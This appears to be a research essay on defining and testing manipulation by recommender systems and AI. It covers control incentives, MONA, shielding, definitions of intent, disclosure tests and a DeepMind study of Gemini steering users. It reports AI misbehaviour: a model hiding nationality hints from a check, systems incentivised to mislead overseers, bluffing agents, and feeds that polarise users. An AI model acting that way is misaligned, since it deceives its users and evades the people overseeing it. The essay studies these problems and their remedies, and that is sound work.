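Farquhar and colleagues give an example of a harmful side effect. The content that most interests a user, given their current view of the world, might also radicalise them. A recommender that optimised only for the user's present interests would then radicalise them without any incentive to do so. The problem is worse when every available post changes people's minds, because no way of scoring the posts can prevent the change.

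Armstrong and Gorman argue that side effects can also closely resemble manipulation. Their example is a game company whose system chooses an opponent for each new player and earns money when the player buys equipment. If the system picks a strong opponent with an expensive, flashy sword, the player concludes that the sword wins matches, although a cheaper one is just as good. The designer could remove the incentive to change the player's opinion of the swords by scoring the system as if that opinion had not changed. But the match also teaches the player about the game, and this knowledge affects purchases too. If knowledge and opinion tend to change together, a system that earns money by changing one will also change the other, and Armstrong warns that it can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the player's opinion.

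A designer could also hold the player's knowledge fixed, and then any other variable that changes with opinion. Each addition leaves the system less able to earn reward. In a reply to the critique, a researcher who helped develop the graphical test agreed that a variable without a control incentive can still be influenced. They had added "instrumental" to the term "control incentive" to make this clearer.

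*Constructive Alignment* (2026) limits the change in preferences itself, whatever caused it. It compares how a user's preferences develop under the system with how they would develop under a baseline policy, and caps both the shift in any one step and the total shift. These caps would apply to the single partisan item that the myopic news app shows as an experiment, which a path-specific objective ignores. They would apply equally to the first jazz song, because it changes preferences by the same amount.

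### Keeping useful influence

A path-specific objective gives no credit for useful influence either, so the music app's listener never learns to like jazz. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that could allow some of this influence back in. The system is myopic, so it maximises only the reward for its present step, but that reward has two parts:

reward now + approval

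The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The system can therefore learn to take actions with long-term benefits, but only when the overseer can foresee those benefits. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that such a system has no control incentive on any later state. They treat the recommender with a frozen preference model as a special case that omits the real reward and uses only the approval.

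With this method, the two apps could behave differently. An overseer who knows that the listener wants to like jazz might give a jazz song 0.3 points of approval, bringing its total to 0.6, compared with 0.5 for pop. An overseer of the news app would give partisan items no approval, so balanced items would score higher, 0.5 to 0.3. The click numbers are still identical, and the difference comes entirely from what the overseer knows about the two users.

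The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. If the news company set it equal to the extra clicks that followed, the first partisan item would earn 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 points and the old incentive would return. An experiment with loan applications found the same problem. A language model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. In the training data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, while training with MONA did not. The hints returned when the approval was instead determined by having a frozen model make the decision and checking the result.

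Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained with this method still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. They also expect it to earn less reward than an ordinarily trained system, and in January 2025 they did not recommend the method for systems that existed then.

Another way to keep useful influence is to forbid only the harmful kind. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) compared this with a path-specific objective in two small games. In the first, an agent that is usually strong but sometimes weak chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees only this choice decides whether to attack. An ordinary agent learned to bluff by defending even when it was weak. Cutting the link between the agent's choice and the opponent's decision during training made the agent honest.

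In the second game, the agent knows a number that another player has to guess, and it earns points only through that player's guess. With the link cut, the agent's actions could not affect its reward, so it learned nothing.

Sahbane and colleagues had more success with "shielding," which leaves the link in place and rejects any policy that a separate check finds deceptive. The shielded agent learned to report the number honestly. Their check tried every possible situation, which may not be feasible outside small games. It also needed a definition of deception precise enough for a program to apply. By their definition, an agent deceives another only if it intentionally influences the other's decision.

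## Manipulation as intended influence

Shielding, the method that worked best for Sahbane and colleagues, rejects a policy only if the agent intentionally deceives another player. A similar rule for recommenders would allow a feed to change its users by accident but not intentionally. To apply it, a designer needs a definition of what it means for software to intend a change in its user, and a way to test for that intent.

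### Why intent might matter

The news app that plans ahead and the myopic one that experiments both make the reader partisan and get 8.4 expected clicks. But the planning app changes the reader as a means to more clicks, while the myopic app does so by accident.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* uses a similar case to defend making intent a requirement for manipulation. A system that is still exploring may do something covert and harmful that happens to raise its reward, and then not do it again. Without the intent requirement, this accident would count as manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers also require intent. Massimo Renzo, for example, holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their own reasons for acting.

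### Conditions from criminal law

Courts regularly have to decide whether a defendant meant to cause a result, because the answer can separate murder from manslaughter. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, uses British and American criminal law to write conditions for software. An agent directly intends a result when:

1. it could have acted differently;
2. it can observe or infer the result;
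3. by its own estimate, its action can cause the result;
4. it aims at the result, or it had an alternative that, by its own estimate, was less likely to cause it.

An intended result doesn't have to be likely. An assassin who fires from very far away, expecting to miss, still intends to hit. The attempt doesn't have to succeed either, and in Britain a person can be guilty of attempting a crime that was impossible to commit. So an app that tries to turn its reader partisan and fails still intended to do so, even though measuring the reader's taste would show no change.

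An agent can intend a result without wanting it for its own sake. An English court ruled that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official, because the bribe was a necessary step in his plan. By the same reasoning, an app whose only goal is clicks intends to make its reader partisan if its plan for getting clicks requires a partisan reader.

The second half of condition 4 is the most contentious. Ashton defends it as a description of what courts already do, since they can't look inside a defendant's head. If someone knowingly points a loaded gun at a person and fires, a court infers their intent from that choice. But the clause is very broad when applied to recommenders. Almost every feed could show something that would change its user less, so if a feed predicts its own effects, the clause would count most of them as intended. Ashton acknowledges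 that a very safe self-driving car might never leave the garage, so software built to minimise bad outcomes in this way would need some counterweight.

Criminal law also covers some side effects. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance money isn't aiming to kill the passengers, but knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb goes off. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and in Britain it can be enough for murder. Ashton expects oblique intent to matter more than direct intent for software, because a program with a narrow objective is more likely to do harm while pursuing it than to have harm as its goal.

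### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's causal definition

Ashton's conditions rely on the word "aims", which also needs a definition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define it by asking what the agent would have done if its action had made no difference to the outcome. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. Louis would not have planted the bomb if it had no effect on whether Rufus died, but he would have planted it even if it had no effect on Sibella. He therefore intended to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

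This rule fails if Louis wants both of them dead and either death would be reason enough. He would plant the bomb even if it could affect only one of them, so the rule implies that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest *set* of outcomes that would remove his motive if the bomb couldn't affect them. If both were going to die anyway, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intends to affect both.

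They need a further step because an agent can intend to affect something without intending what actually happens. A surgeon who performs a dangerous cancer operation intends to affect whether the patient survives, but doesn't intend the patient's death. So they add that an agent intends a particular outcome only if no other outcome it considers possible would be better for it.

Whether a result counts as intended depends on the reference set, the alternatives the modeller compares the action with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but he intends only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is another job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents instead.

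### Ward and colleagues' definition

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build on this work in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In the simplest form of their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action just as good for the agent. Suppose Alice waters her plants, but would be just as happy not to if they were sure to grow anyway. Under this definition, she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

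The same test distinguishes side effects from intended effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would leave the garage standing if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but does not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it. Ward and colleagues' definition covers direct intent but not oblique intent.

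They refine the definition in two ways. An agent may have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes, but would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. The refined definition guarantees all three benefits together and requires that no smaller group of them would be enough. The second condition excludes the charity newsletter she also receives, because it plays no part in making the alternative good enough.

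The other refinement deals with chance. A spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield, but some signals never arrive. A submarine that receives none picks a direction at random. If it happens to sail into the mines, the spy did not intentionally cause this, because it would have happened whatever the spy did. Ward and colleagues therefore guarantee an outcome only in particular circumstances, and again require the smallest set of circumstances that works.

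The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π̂ from the reference set:

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U(Y_π|W)]

The left side is the expected reward under the agent's own policy. The right side is the expected reward under the alternative, except that in the circumstances W, the outcomes Y take the values they would have had under π. The agent intends those outcomes in those circumstances if the inequality holds and no smaller choice of Y or W satisfies it.

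### Comedy, drama and addictive content

Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a recommender that receives a reward of 1 if its user watches an item and 0 otherwise. Half of users like comedy and half like drama, and the recommender receives each user's preference as an input. It can show comedy, drama or something addictive. Users watch anything that matches their preference and anything addictive. Two policies therefore earn the full reward, a "helpful" one that matches each user's preference and a "manipulative" one that shows everyone addictive content.

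Under the manipulative policy, the recommender intends to make the user watch, because if the user were going to watch anyway, any other policy would be just as good. Suppose that some users fall asleep with the app running, which earns a high reward. The recommender doesn't intentionally cause this "watching", because it can't affect who falls asleep. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, however, the recommender counts as intending people to watch only when they are asleep, because a sleeping user is its best outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that their own definition avoids this kind of error, since under it an agent can intentionally cause only what its decision causes in its own model of the world.

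The example is less useful for telling the two policies apart, because by the same reasoning the helpful policy also intends the user to watch. The addictive policy seems wrong because of how it gets people to watch, so a test for manipulation has to consider more than the final goal. In the news example, it has to consider the reader's taste.

### The test applied to the news app

The planning app shows partisan items every day. To find out whether it intends to change its reader's taste, suppose that the taste will turn partisan after day one whatever the app shows:

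| Plan | Expected clicks normally | Expected clicks if taste turns partisan regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan every day | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Balanced first, then partisan | 8.0 | 8.6 |
| Balanced every day | 5.0 | 2.3 |

Normally, opening with a balanced item gains 0.2 clicks on the first day but delays the change in taste by a day, which loses 0.6. The total is 0.5 + 0.3 + 8 × 0.9 = 8.0. If the taste is going to change anyway, there is no delay, and the same plan gets 0.5 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.6. This is more than the 8.4 from the app's own plan, so the app intended the change.

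The myopic app, by contrast, intended none of its outcomes. Its experiment earned 0.3 expected clicks, while a balanced item would have earned 0.5. Because the balanced item was already better without any guaranteed outcomes, the smallest set of outcomes that satisfies the inequality is empty. Intent therefore distinguishes the two apps, even though they have the same reader and the same total clicks.

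The table also shows that the test can miss an intention to change taste. If the reference set contains only the plan of showing balanced items every day, the guarantee makes that plan worse, because a partisan reader clicks on few balanced items. The test then finds no intention to change taste. A company could therefore clear its app by comparing it only with a balanced front page. To prevent this, the reference set needs a plan that benefits from partisan taste but does less to produce it.

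What counts as intended also depends on the modeller's choice of variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider someone who diverts a runaway trolley into a man on a side track so that his body will stop it before it hits five other people. This person intends to kill the man if the model uses a single variable for hitting him and for his death, but only to hit him if the model uses separate variables. Similarly, a modeller could separate a reader's taste in articles from the reader's political opinions, and let only taste affect clicks. The app would then intend to change the reader's taste, with the new opinions as a side effect. Oblique intent could cover such cases, and *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), also by Ashton, adds it to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework.

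### Intentions and incentives

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward. Conversely, wherever there is such a path, some choice of probabilities and rewards makes the outcome intentional. The graphical test for an instrumental control incentive is the same. Removing the path through taste, as a path-specific objective does, therefore also removes any intention to change taste, provided that the system plans according to the redrawn diagram.

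Incentive and intention can still give different answers once the numbers are filled in, because an intention concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy, which an incentive need not reflect. For example, the news app that discounts later days heavily shows only balanced items, for the clicks they get today. It has an incentive on its reader's taste. But compared with showing partisan items throughout, it doesn't intend to keep that taste broad, because guaranteeing broad taste would make the partisan plan even worse.

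### Inferring intent from behaviour

These calculations require the agent's beliefs and goals, which an outsider rarely knows, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of the test. The examiner makes an outcome certain and, if the agent changes its policy in response, concludes that the agent intended the outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that this version gives the same results as the original definition when the agent always finds the best policy for its circumstances and changes policy only to gain reward.

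They apply the test to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent was trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course when the coin moved, so it intended to get the coin. Both agents would look equally successful on levels with the coin at the far right.

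Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but carried on when the user mentioned an apple instead. They then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user towards "monkey" first and moved on to "banana" once the user had said it. This is the pattern to look for in a recommender that changes a user's taste as a step towards clicks.

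Another test was harder to interpret because it is difficult to change only one thing in a prompt. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, this implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make it, since it stopped once the user had that knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised their purpose from the start, and the new wording shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless.

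### Discovering Agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea to define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it isn't an agent because it would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

Their method works by experiment. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The experimenter changes one of these facts, gives the mouse time to learn about the change, and records whether its behaviour changes. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse starts going left. To distinguish means from ends, the experimenter then makes the cheese independent of where the mouse goes. The mouse no longer adjusts to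 how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese.

Whether software counts as an agent under this definition depends largely on whether the experiment includes training. A trained policy that no longer learns usually isn't an agent, because it keeps behaving the same way when the world changes. The policy together with its training process usually is, because training in a different world would have produced a different policy. To test a news app for intent, an examiner may therefore have to retrain it with simulated readers who turn partisan whatever it shows them, and see whether it still opens with a partisan item.

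Kenton and colleagues apply their method to the recommender that earns reward for clicks predicted by a frozen preference model instead of real clicks. The influence diagram for this design has no path from the user's changed opinions to the reward, so the design appears to be safe. Their experiment also tests whether training would produce a different recommender if people reacted differently to recommendations.

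Whether a recommender's policy would change if people reacted differently to recommendations depends on where the user model came from. If the company built the model from the clicks of people who had already seen a series of recommendations, different reactions would change the data, then the predicted clicks and then the policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence. If the company used a procedure that keeps those reactions out of the data, the policy would stay the same.

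In the cat and panda example, a recommender whose model learned from whole series of posts would switch from pandas to cats if one panda post no longer made people want more, while a recommender whose model learned from single posts would show cats either way. Because the same diagram fits both designs, Kenton and colleagues warn that designers can rely on such diagrams only when nothing except the system's decisions adapts to how the rest of the world works.

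### Hidden models and imperfect agents

Ashton is optimistic about looking for intent in software, because an examiner can inspect a program's workings but a court can't inspect a defendant's mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* is less optimistic, since many systems have no explicit model of the world to inspect. For example, the algorithm that learned to polarise users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation did not forecast anyone's politics. Ashton replies that such algorithms still plan implicitly, because the value of later states influences their choices. Even so, an examiner would struggle to tell whether the algorithm "foresaw" a change in the user. A system may also represent the world in terms that don't correspond to human concepts such as taste.

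Behavioural tests avoid this problem, but the proof behind them assumes an agent that always finds the best policy. A poorly trained news app might keep opening with partisan items after it no longer needed to, and the test would wrongly clear it. The GPT-4 translation may be the opposite error, where the test finds intent that isn't there. Ward and colleagues also say that checking every possible combination of outcomes is infeasible. These tests could provide good evidence in a simulator, where retraining is easy and the examiner controls how users change. They provide much weaker evidence about a recommender that an outsider can only query.

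### Recklessness

A system can also do harm without intending it. The myopic clickbait recommender erodes its users' trust. Because it gains nothing from this, it doesn't intend the damage under Ward and colleagues' definition.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* reports the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that people can manipulate others without being aware of intending to. It is enough that they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. A recommender that pursues clicks regardless of how this affects its users seems to fit this description well.

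Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have adapted, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. This definition is hard to apply to the myopic app, which makes no estimate of what the user will like tomorrow and so has no risk to consciously disregard. The company that runs the app may well know the risk, and avoiding finding out may not protect it, because some courts treat deliberate ignorance as equivalent to knowledge.

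Ashton argues that recklessness will be harder for programmers to prevent than intent. They need an outside standard of acceptable risk, which may change, and a ranking of how bad different outcomes are, since a 0.5% chance of breaking a window is less serious than a 0.5% chance of killing someone. For a recommender, they would have to rank changes in people's preferences, which the strict position on incentives was meant to avoid. Scale makes the problem worse, because a feed with a one in 10,000 chance of radicalising any given reader will radicalise about ten in every 100,000.

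Even so, a rule that doesn't cover recklessness would reward companies for building systems that don't predict the consequences of their actions. Market regulators have already had to decide whether to require intent. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, conduct must be intentional to count as market manipulation in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom.

### Welcome changes

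The music app has the same click numbers as the news app, so the table above applies to it too. If the listener were going to become a jazz fan after day one anyway, opening with a pop song would get the app 8.6 expected clicks instead of 8.4. The app therefore intends to change the listener's taste. A ban on intended influence would stop it from doing what the listener wants, and would also rule out good mathematics tutoring.

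Defenders of intent can reply that it was never the only condition for manipulation. Most philosophers who require it add another, such as harm to the target's reasoning or hidden influence. Under Gregory Whitfield's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a manipulator tries to make people want or do something *other than* what the manipulator takes their will or preference to be. This condition bears directly on the two apps.

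Whether this condition clears the music app of manipulation depends on which preference counts. The listener currently prefers pop but wants to come to like jazz. If the wish to change counts, the music app acts in line with its user's will and the news app acts against its user's. But the condition refers to what the manipulator *believes* the user wants, and neither app has any estimate of that. Their records contain only clicks, which are the same for both users.

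## Manipulation as influence that bypasses reason

Another family of views defines manipulation by how influence works on the person it reaches. Someone who offers an argument lets the listener judge it, whereas a manipulator, on these views, bypasses or distorts that judgement to get a result. A designer who accepts such a view may not need to work out what a recommender intends or believes, which helps when a system's records contain only clicks.

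Recommender systems seldom influence people by giving them reasons. In *Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a 2012 experiment in which Facebook's data scientists altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Some users saw fewer posts with positive words, and others saw fewer with negative words. Each group then wrote fewer posts of the kind it had seen less of. Facebook gave these users no reason to feel better or worse, and they couldn't tell from their feeds which posts were missing.

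### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue in *Online Manipulation* (2018) that manipulation is at its core hidden influence, which subverts a person's power to make decisions. Their later paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), describes how information technology finds and exploits weaknesses in the way people decide, without their noticing. Victims may lose money, but the deeper harm is to their autonomy. Persuasion and coercion differ from manipulation because a person who hears an argument or a threat is aware of it.

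The news app seems to fit this definition. Its readers know that software picks their articles, but not that it picks partisan ones because partisan readers click more. But the music app's listener doesn't know the equivalent fact about jazz either. Both users are also susceptible in the same way, since each comes to like what the app shows them. If that is a weakness in the news reader, it is hard to see why it isn't one in the listener.

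The definition also has to specify what must be hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, lists three candidates: the intended result, the psychological mechanism, and the way in which the influence came about. The choice matters for recommenders because most people realise that a feed is designed to attract their attention, but few know how it ranks posts. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests that many AI systems may already count as covert simply because people understand them poorly. But a definition of manipulation that covers every system people don't understand would also cover harmless ones.

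Covertness is also hard to measure. The simplest method is to ask users whether they noticed what the system was doing, but they may be wrong, and the question itself can prompt them to answer yes. Researchers could instead measure how well users understand the system, for example by having them predict what it will do. That standard is demanding when even the designers don't fully understand the system.

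Klenk's more basic objection is that manipulation can work in plain sight, as guilt trips do. An estate agent may bake cookies before a viewing so the house smells homely, and buyers who see through this may still feel more at home. Subscription services often make cancelling so tedious that customers give up, a design known as a "roach motel". These customers know what is happening. In the book's *Epilogue* (2025), Sunstein calls such friction "sludge" and describes it as a tool of manipulators.

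Klenk also worries that the hidden-influence view may shift responsibility from companies to users. If manipulation has to be hidden, exposing it ends it, and regulators may be tempted to teach people to be more alert when they should be restraining the companies. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, disputes the link between manipulation and lost autonomy. It argues that a person can fall for manipulation and remain fully autonomous, so only experiments can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

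### Trickery, pressure and disrespect

Robert Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups accounts of manipulation into three kinds, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. His examples show why one of these accounts may not be enough. Irving wants Tonya to do one thing and not another. He might nag her, threaten to sulk, play up her fears about the alternative, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Nagging hides nothing and leaves Tonya's reasoning alone, but making her doubt her judgement interferes with her reasoning directly.

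Noggle's account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. As *Interpersonal Manipulation* summarises it, manipulators try to make other people violate what the manipulators regard as the norms of belief, desire or emotion. A scammer who poses as a relative in need of money tries to create a belief he knows is false. But a campaigner who spreads alarm she sincerely thinks is warranted isn't tricking anyone, even if she is mistaken about the danger. Noggle later broadened the account to cover any intention to induce a mistake, mainly to include pressure.

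Both versions depend on the manipulator's intentions, so they raise the previous section's difficulty again. Klenk illustrates it with automated A/B testing, in which software tries several versions of a web page and adopts whichever sells most. The winning version may mislead customers even though nobody intended to trick them. The same applies to a news app trained on clicks, which has no view about what its readers ought to believe.

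Sunstein uses a broader idea. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". His earlier *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) counted an action as manipulative if it did not sufficiently *engage* that capacity. A jazz song changes a listener's taste through familiarity and engages very little reflection, so the music app looks manipulative under the 2015 wording. Under the 2025 wording, the listener's earlier decision to learn to like jazz matters, because an app that plays jazz can respect that decision. The news reader has made no such decision. It is less clear whether an app *respects* a decision if it has no information about it and happens to act in line with it to get clicks.

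Sunstein also separates the question of whether something is manipulative from whether it is wrong. If a doctor manipulated a patient into giving up a dangerous habit, Sunstein would call it manipulation before asking whether it was justified. His test cases include a feed that maximises engagement, to which some teenagers seem to become addicted, and frightening pictures on cigarette packets. On his approach, both could be manipulative even if only the feed is wrong.

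Zachary Kenton, who later worked on the experiments for discovering agents, proposed an even wider definition with his co-authors in 2021. They were writing about language models and left intent out altogether. As *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* and Klenk report it, a system manipulates someone if the person's response benefits the system and at least one of these conditions holds:

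- the influence bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
- it left the person in a faulty mental state, such as a false belief;
- it put the person under pressure, with repercussions for not going along.

Kenton and his co-authors chose a wide definition because a system that avoids more kinds of influence should be safer. They acknowledge that it may be too wide and could count a story that plays on its readers' emotions as manipulation. Klenk adds the practical objection that each condition calls for a different remedy. A notice that reveals hidden influence, for example, does nothing about pressure, so a designer who learns only that a system is "manipulative" doesn't know what to fix.

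### Testimony and one-sided evidence

Klenk takes "bypassing" in the first of these conditions to mean that influence works without conscious deliberation, and argues that much harmless influence works this way. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions usually trusts the answer without weighing it up, but the stranger hasn't manipulated the traveller. People also rely on mental shortcuts, such as guessing that the city they have heard of is the larger one. This shortcut is sensible wherever famous cities do tend to be larger, and prompting people to use it need not be manipulative.

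The condition also misses some manipulation, because peer pressure and charm can work on people whose reasoning is intact. Some manipulation even depends on good reasoning. A politician with no religious beliefs might quote the Bible so that religious voters will take him for one of them. He needs them to notice the quotations, infer that he shares their values and treat this as a reason to vote for him.

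A news feed's one-sided selection of true stories can also rely on good reasoning, since readers may draw a sensible conclusion from what they see. Each article may be accurate and well argued, so an examiner has to look at the whole sequence of recommendations to find the fault.

Defenders of the bypassing view can reply that "bypassing" should mean insensitivity to reasons, not a lack of conscious thought. Trust in testimony is sensitive to reasons, because the traveller would ignore the directions after learning that the stranger was a prankster. The religious voters would presumably also change their minds if they learned why the politician was quoting the Bible. This version gets both cases right, and it suggests an experiment in which researchers tell people the relevant facts about an influence and check whether it still works.

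### Indifference to reasons

Klenk prefers to drop bypassing and look at why the manipulator chose a particular method. On his "indifference" account, influence is manipulative if it meets two conditions:

1. it aims at some effect on a person;
2. the aim of revealing reasons to that person does not explain the choice of method.

A fraudster who messages a parent while posing as their child in distress may not care whether the message works by deceiving the parent, frightening them or wearing them down. Noggle identifies manipulation by the intention to deceive, while Klenk identifies it by the willingness to use whatever works. Klenk compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

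The account can apply to systems without minds, because "aim" can refer to a function. The function of a "watch next" suggestion may be to keep people watching. If revealing reasons isn't part of that function, Klenk counts the suggestion as manipulative. This covers the automated A/B test and the myopic clickbait recommender, which didn't qualify as manipulative under the test for intent.

On this account, a system trained only on engagement is always indifferent, because its reward counts only clicks and the aim of revealing reasons never explains what it shows. It is indifferent when it turns someone who reads broadly into a partisan, but also when it shows that reader a balanced article or plays a pop song for someone who loves pop. Klenk sees a similar risk for generative AI, which might turn out to be manipulative by its nature, and says that this would blur a boundary that plausibly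 exists. The test can't help a designer choose between two recommenders trained on clicks, because it classifies both as manipulative.

Klenk suggests making the account more discriminating by comparing what the system showed a user with what it would have shown if its aim had been to reveal reasons to that user. Suppose an editor who wanted to inform the news reader would choose balanced items on all ten days. The news app that plans ahead shows partisan items instead, so it differs from the editor every day. A teacher helping the listener to appreciate jazz would play jazz every day, since hearing it is the main way to learn what there is to like in it. The music app does the same, so it never differs from the teacher.

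The comparison therefore separates the two apps, but only because the examiner knows what each user wants. It can also fail to detect an indifferent app. The news app that heavily discounts later clicks shows balanced items every day, as the editor would, but it would drop them as soon as something else got more clicks that day. A match is therefore only weak evidence of concern for the reader, although a mismatch is still evidence of indifference.

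It is also unclear how much concern for revealing reasons is enough. If a company added a small reward for informative articles to a large reward for clicks, the aim of revealing reasons would partly explain some recommendations. Klenk accepts that the account needs more work on what it takes to reveal reasons and on how to detect indifference in practice.

### The disclosure test

If manipulation is insensitive to reasons, researchers can test for it experimentally by asking whether the change would still occur if the user knew what the system was doing and why. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* provides a basis for this test by arguing that people who are aware of an influence and meaningfully assent to it are open to persuasion, not victims of manipulation.

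A fair test needs full disclosure, and the broad definition of subliminal techniques that Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) favour in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* can serve as a checklist for what to disclose. It covers influence whose target is likely to be unaware of the attempt, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs. The news app would have to tell its readers something like this: "We are showing you partisan articles. People who read them tend to become more partisan, and partisan readers click more." The music app would have to give its listeners the same message about jazz.

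The experimenter would assign users at random to receive the message or not, and compare how many change in each group. Suppose that without the message all ten users of each app change, as in the original examples. With it, all ten music users still come to like jazz, since that is what they wanted, but only two in ten news users turn partisan. These figures are assumptions, chosen to show how the test works:

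| App | Users who change without disclosure | Users who change with disclosure | Expected clicks per user without disclosure | Expected clicks per user with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music (all jazz) | 10 in 10 | 10 in 10 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| News (all partisan) | 10 in 10 | 2 in 10 | 8.4 | 4.1 |

The share of users who change does not fall for the music app, but it falls by 80 percentage points for the news app. The size of the drop measures how much the influence depends on people not knowing about it. Unlike the click figures in the original examples, this measure distinguishes the two apps.

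Disclosure would also change which items get the news app the most clicks. When every item is partisan, a reader who turns partisan still gives 8.4 expected clicks over ten days, but one who stays broad gives only 3.0. If two readers in ten turn partisan, the average is 0.2 × 8.4 + 0.8 × 3.0 = 4.08, compared with 5.0 for balanced items. If the app had to choose one plan for everyone, balanced items would get more clicks unless more than about 37% of informed readers turned partisan. The music app would keep playing jazz. A duty to disclose could therefore remove the reward for the unwanted change and keep the reward for the wanted one, whereas the path-specific objective removes both. The calculation assumes that the message doesn't affect clicks in any other way.

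### What disclosure misses

The test works badly when influence still works after people are told about it. The smell of cookies still makes a house feel homely after the agent has explained it, and a twelve-page cancellation form takes just as long to fill in when people know why it is that long. Repeated exposure may also affect people's tastes whether or not they know about it. The news app would have come close to passing the test if nine in ten informed readers had turned partisan against their wishes.

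An examiner can partly fix this by also asking whether informed users agree to the change. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* classes influence that people are aware of but don't agree to as coercion. "Coercion" seems an odd word for an influence like the smell of cookies, but the distinction keeps examiners from treating awareness as agreement.

The test can also make the opposite error and count harmless influence as manipulative, because some people resist any influence once they notice it, even when it would do them good. A listener might enjoy drifting into jazz but resent a message explaining that jazz fans click more.

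Much also depends on who writes the message. A company could write "We personalise your feed to show you what matters to you", which is a disclosure of a kind but probably wouldn't stop anyone turning partisan. The company may also not know what to disclose. Kasirzadeh and Evans's algorithm learned its polarising strategy by itself, so a company using it would have to discover the strategy before disclosing it.

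### Google DeepMind's study of process and outcome

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a large Google DeepMind experiment with language models, which gives some idea of how researchers might measure such influence. The paper defines manipulation as influence that circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, and it distinguishes two harms. *Process harm* is the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning, which the paper treats as harmful even if it fails. *Outcome harm* occurs when the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person.

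They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and rated it again. They then had chances to act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The researchers assigned them to one of three conditions:

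- **Explicit steering:** they talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to push them towards one side using manipulative tactics.
- **Non-explicit steering:** they talked to the same model with the same kind of covert goal, but its instructions didn't mention these tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- **Control:** they read cards that favoured one side, without any AI.

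To measure the process of manipulation, a second language model checked the public policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, and maligning other groups. It found at least one in 30.3% of the first model's responses when that model was instructed to use such tactics (explicit steering) and in 8.8% when it was not (non-explicit steering).

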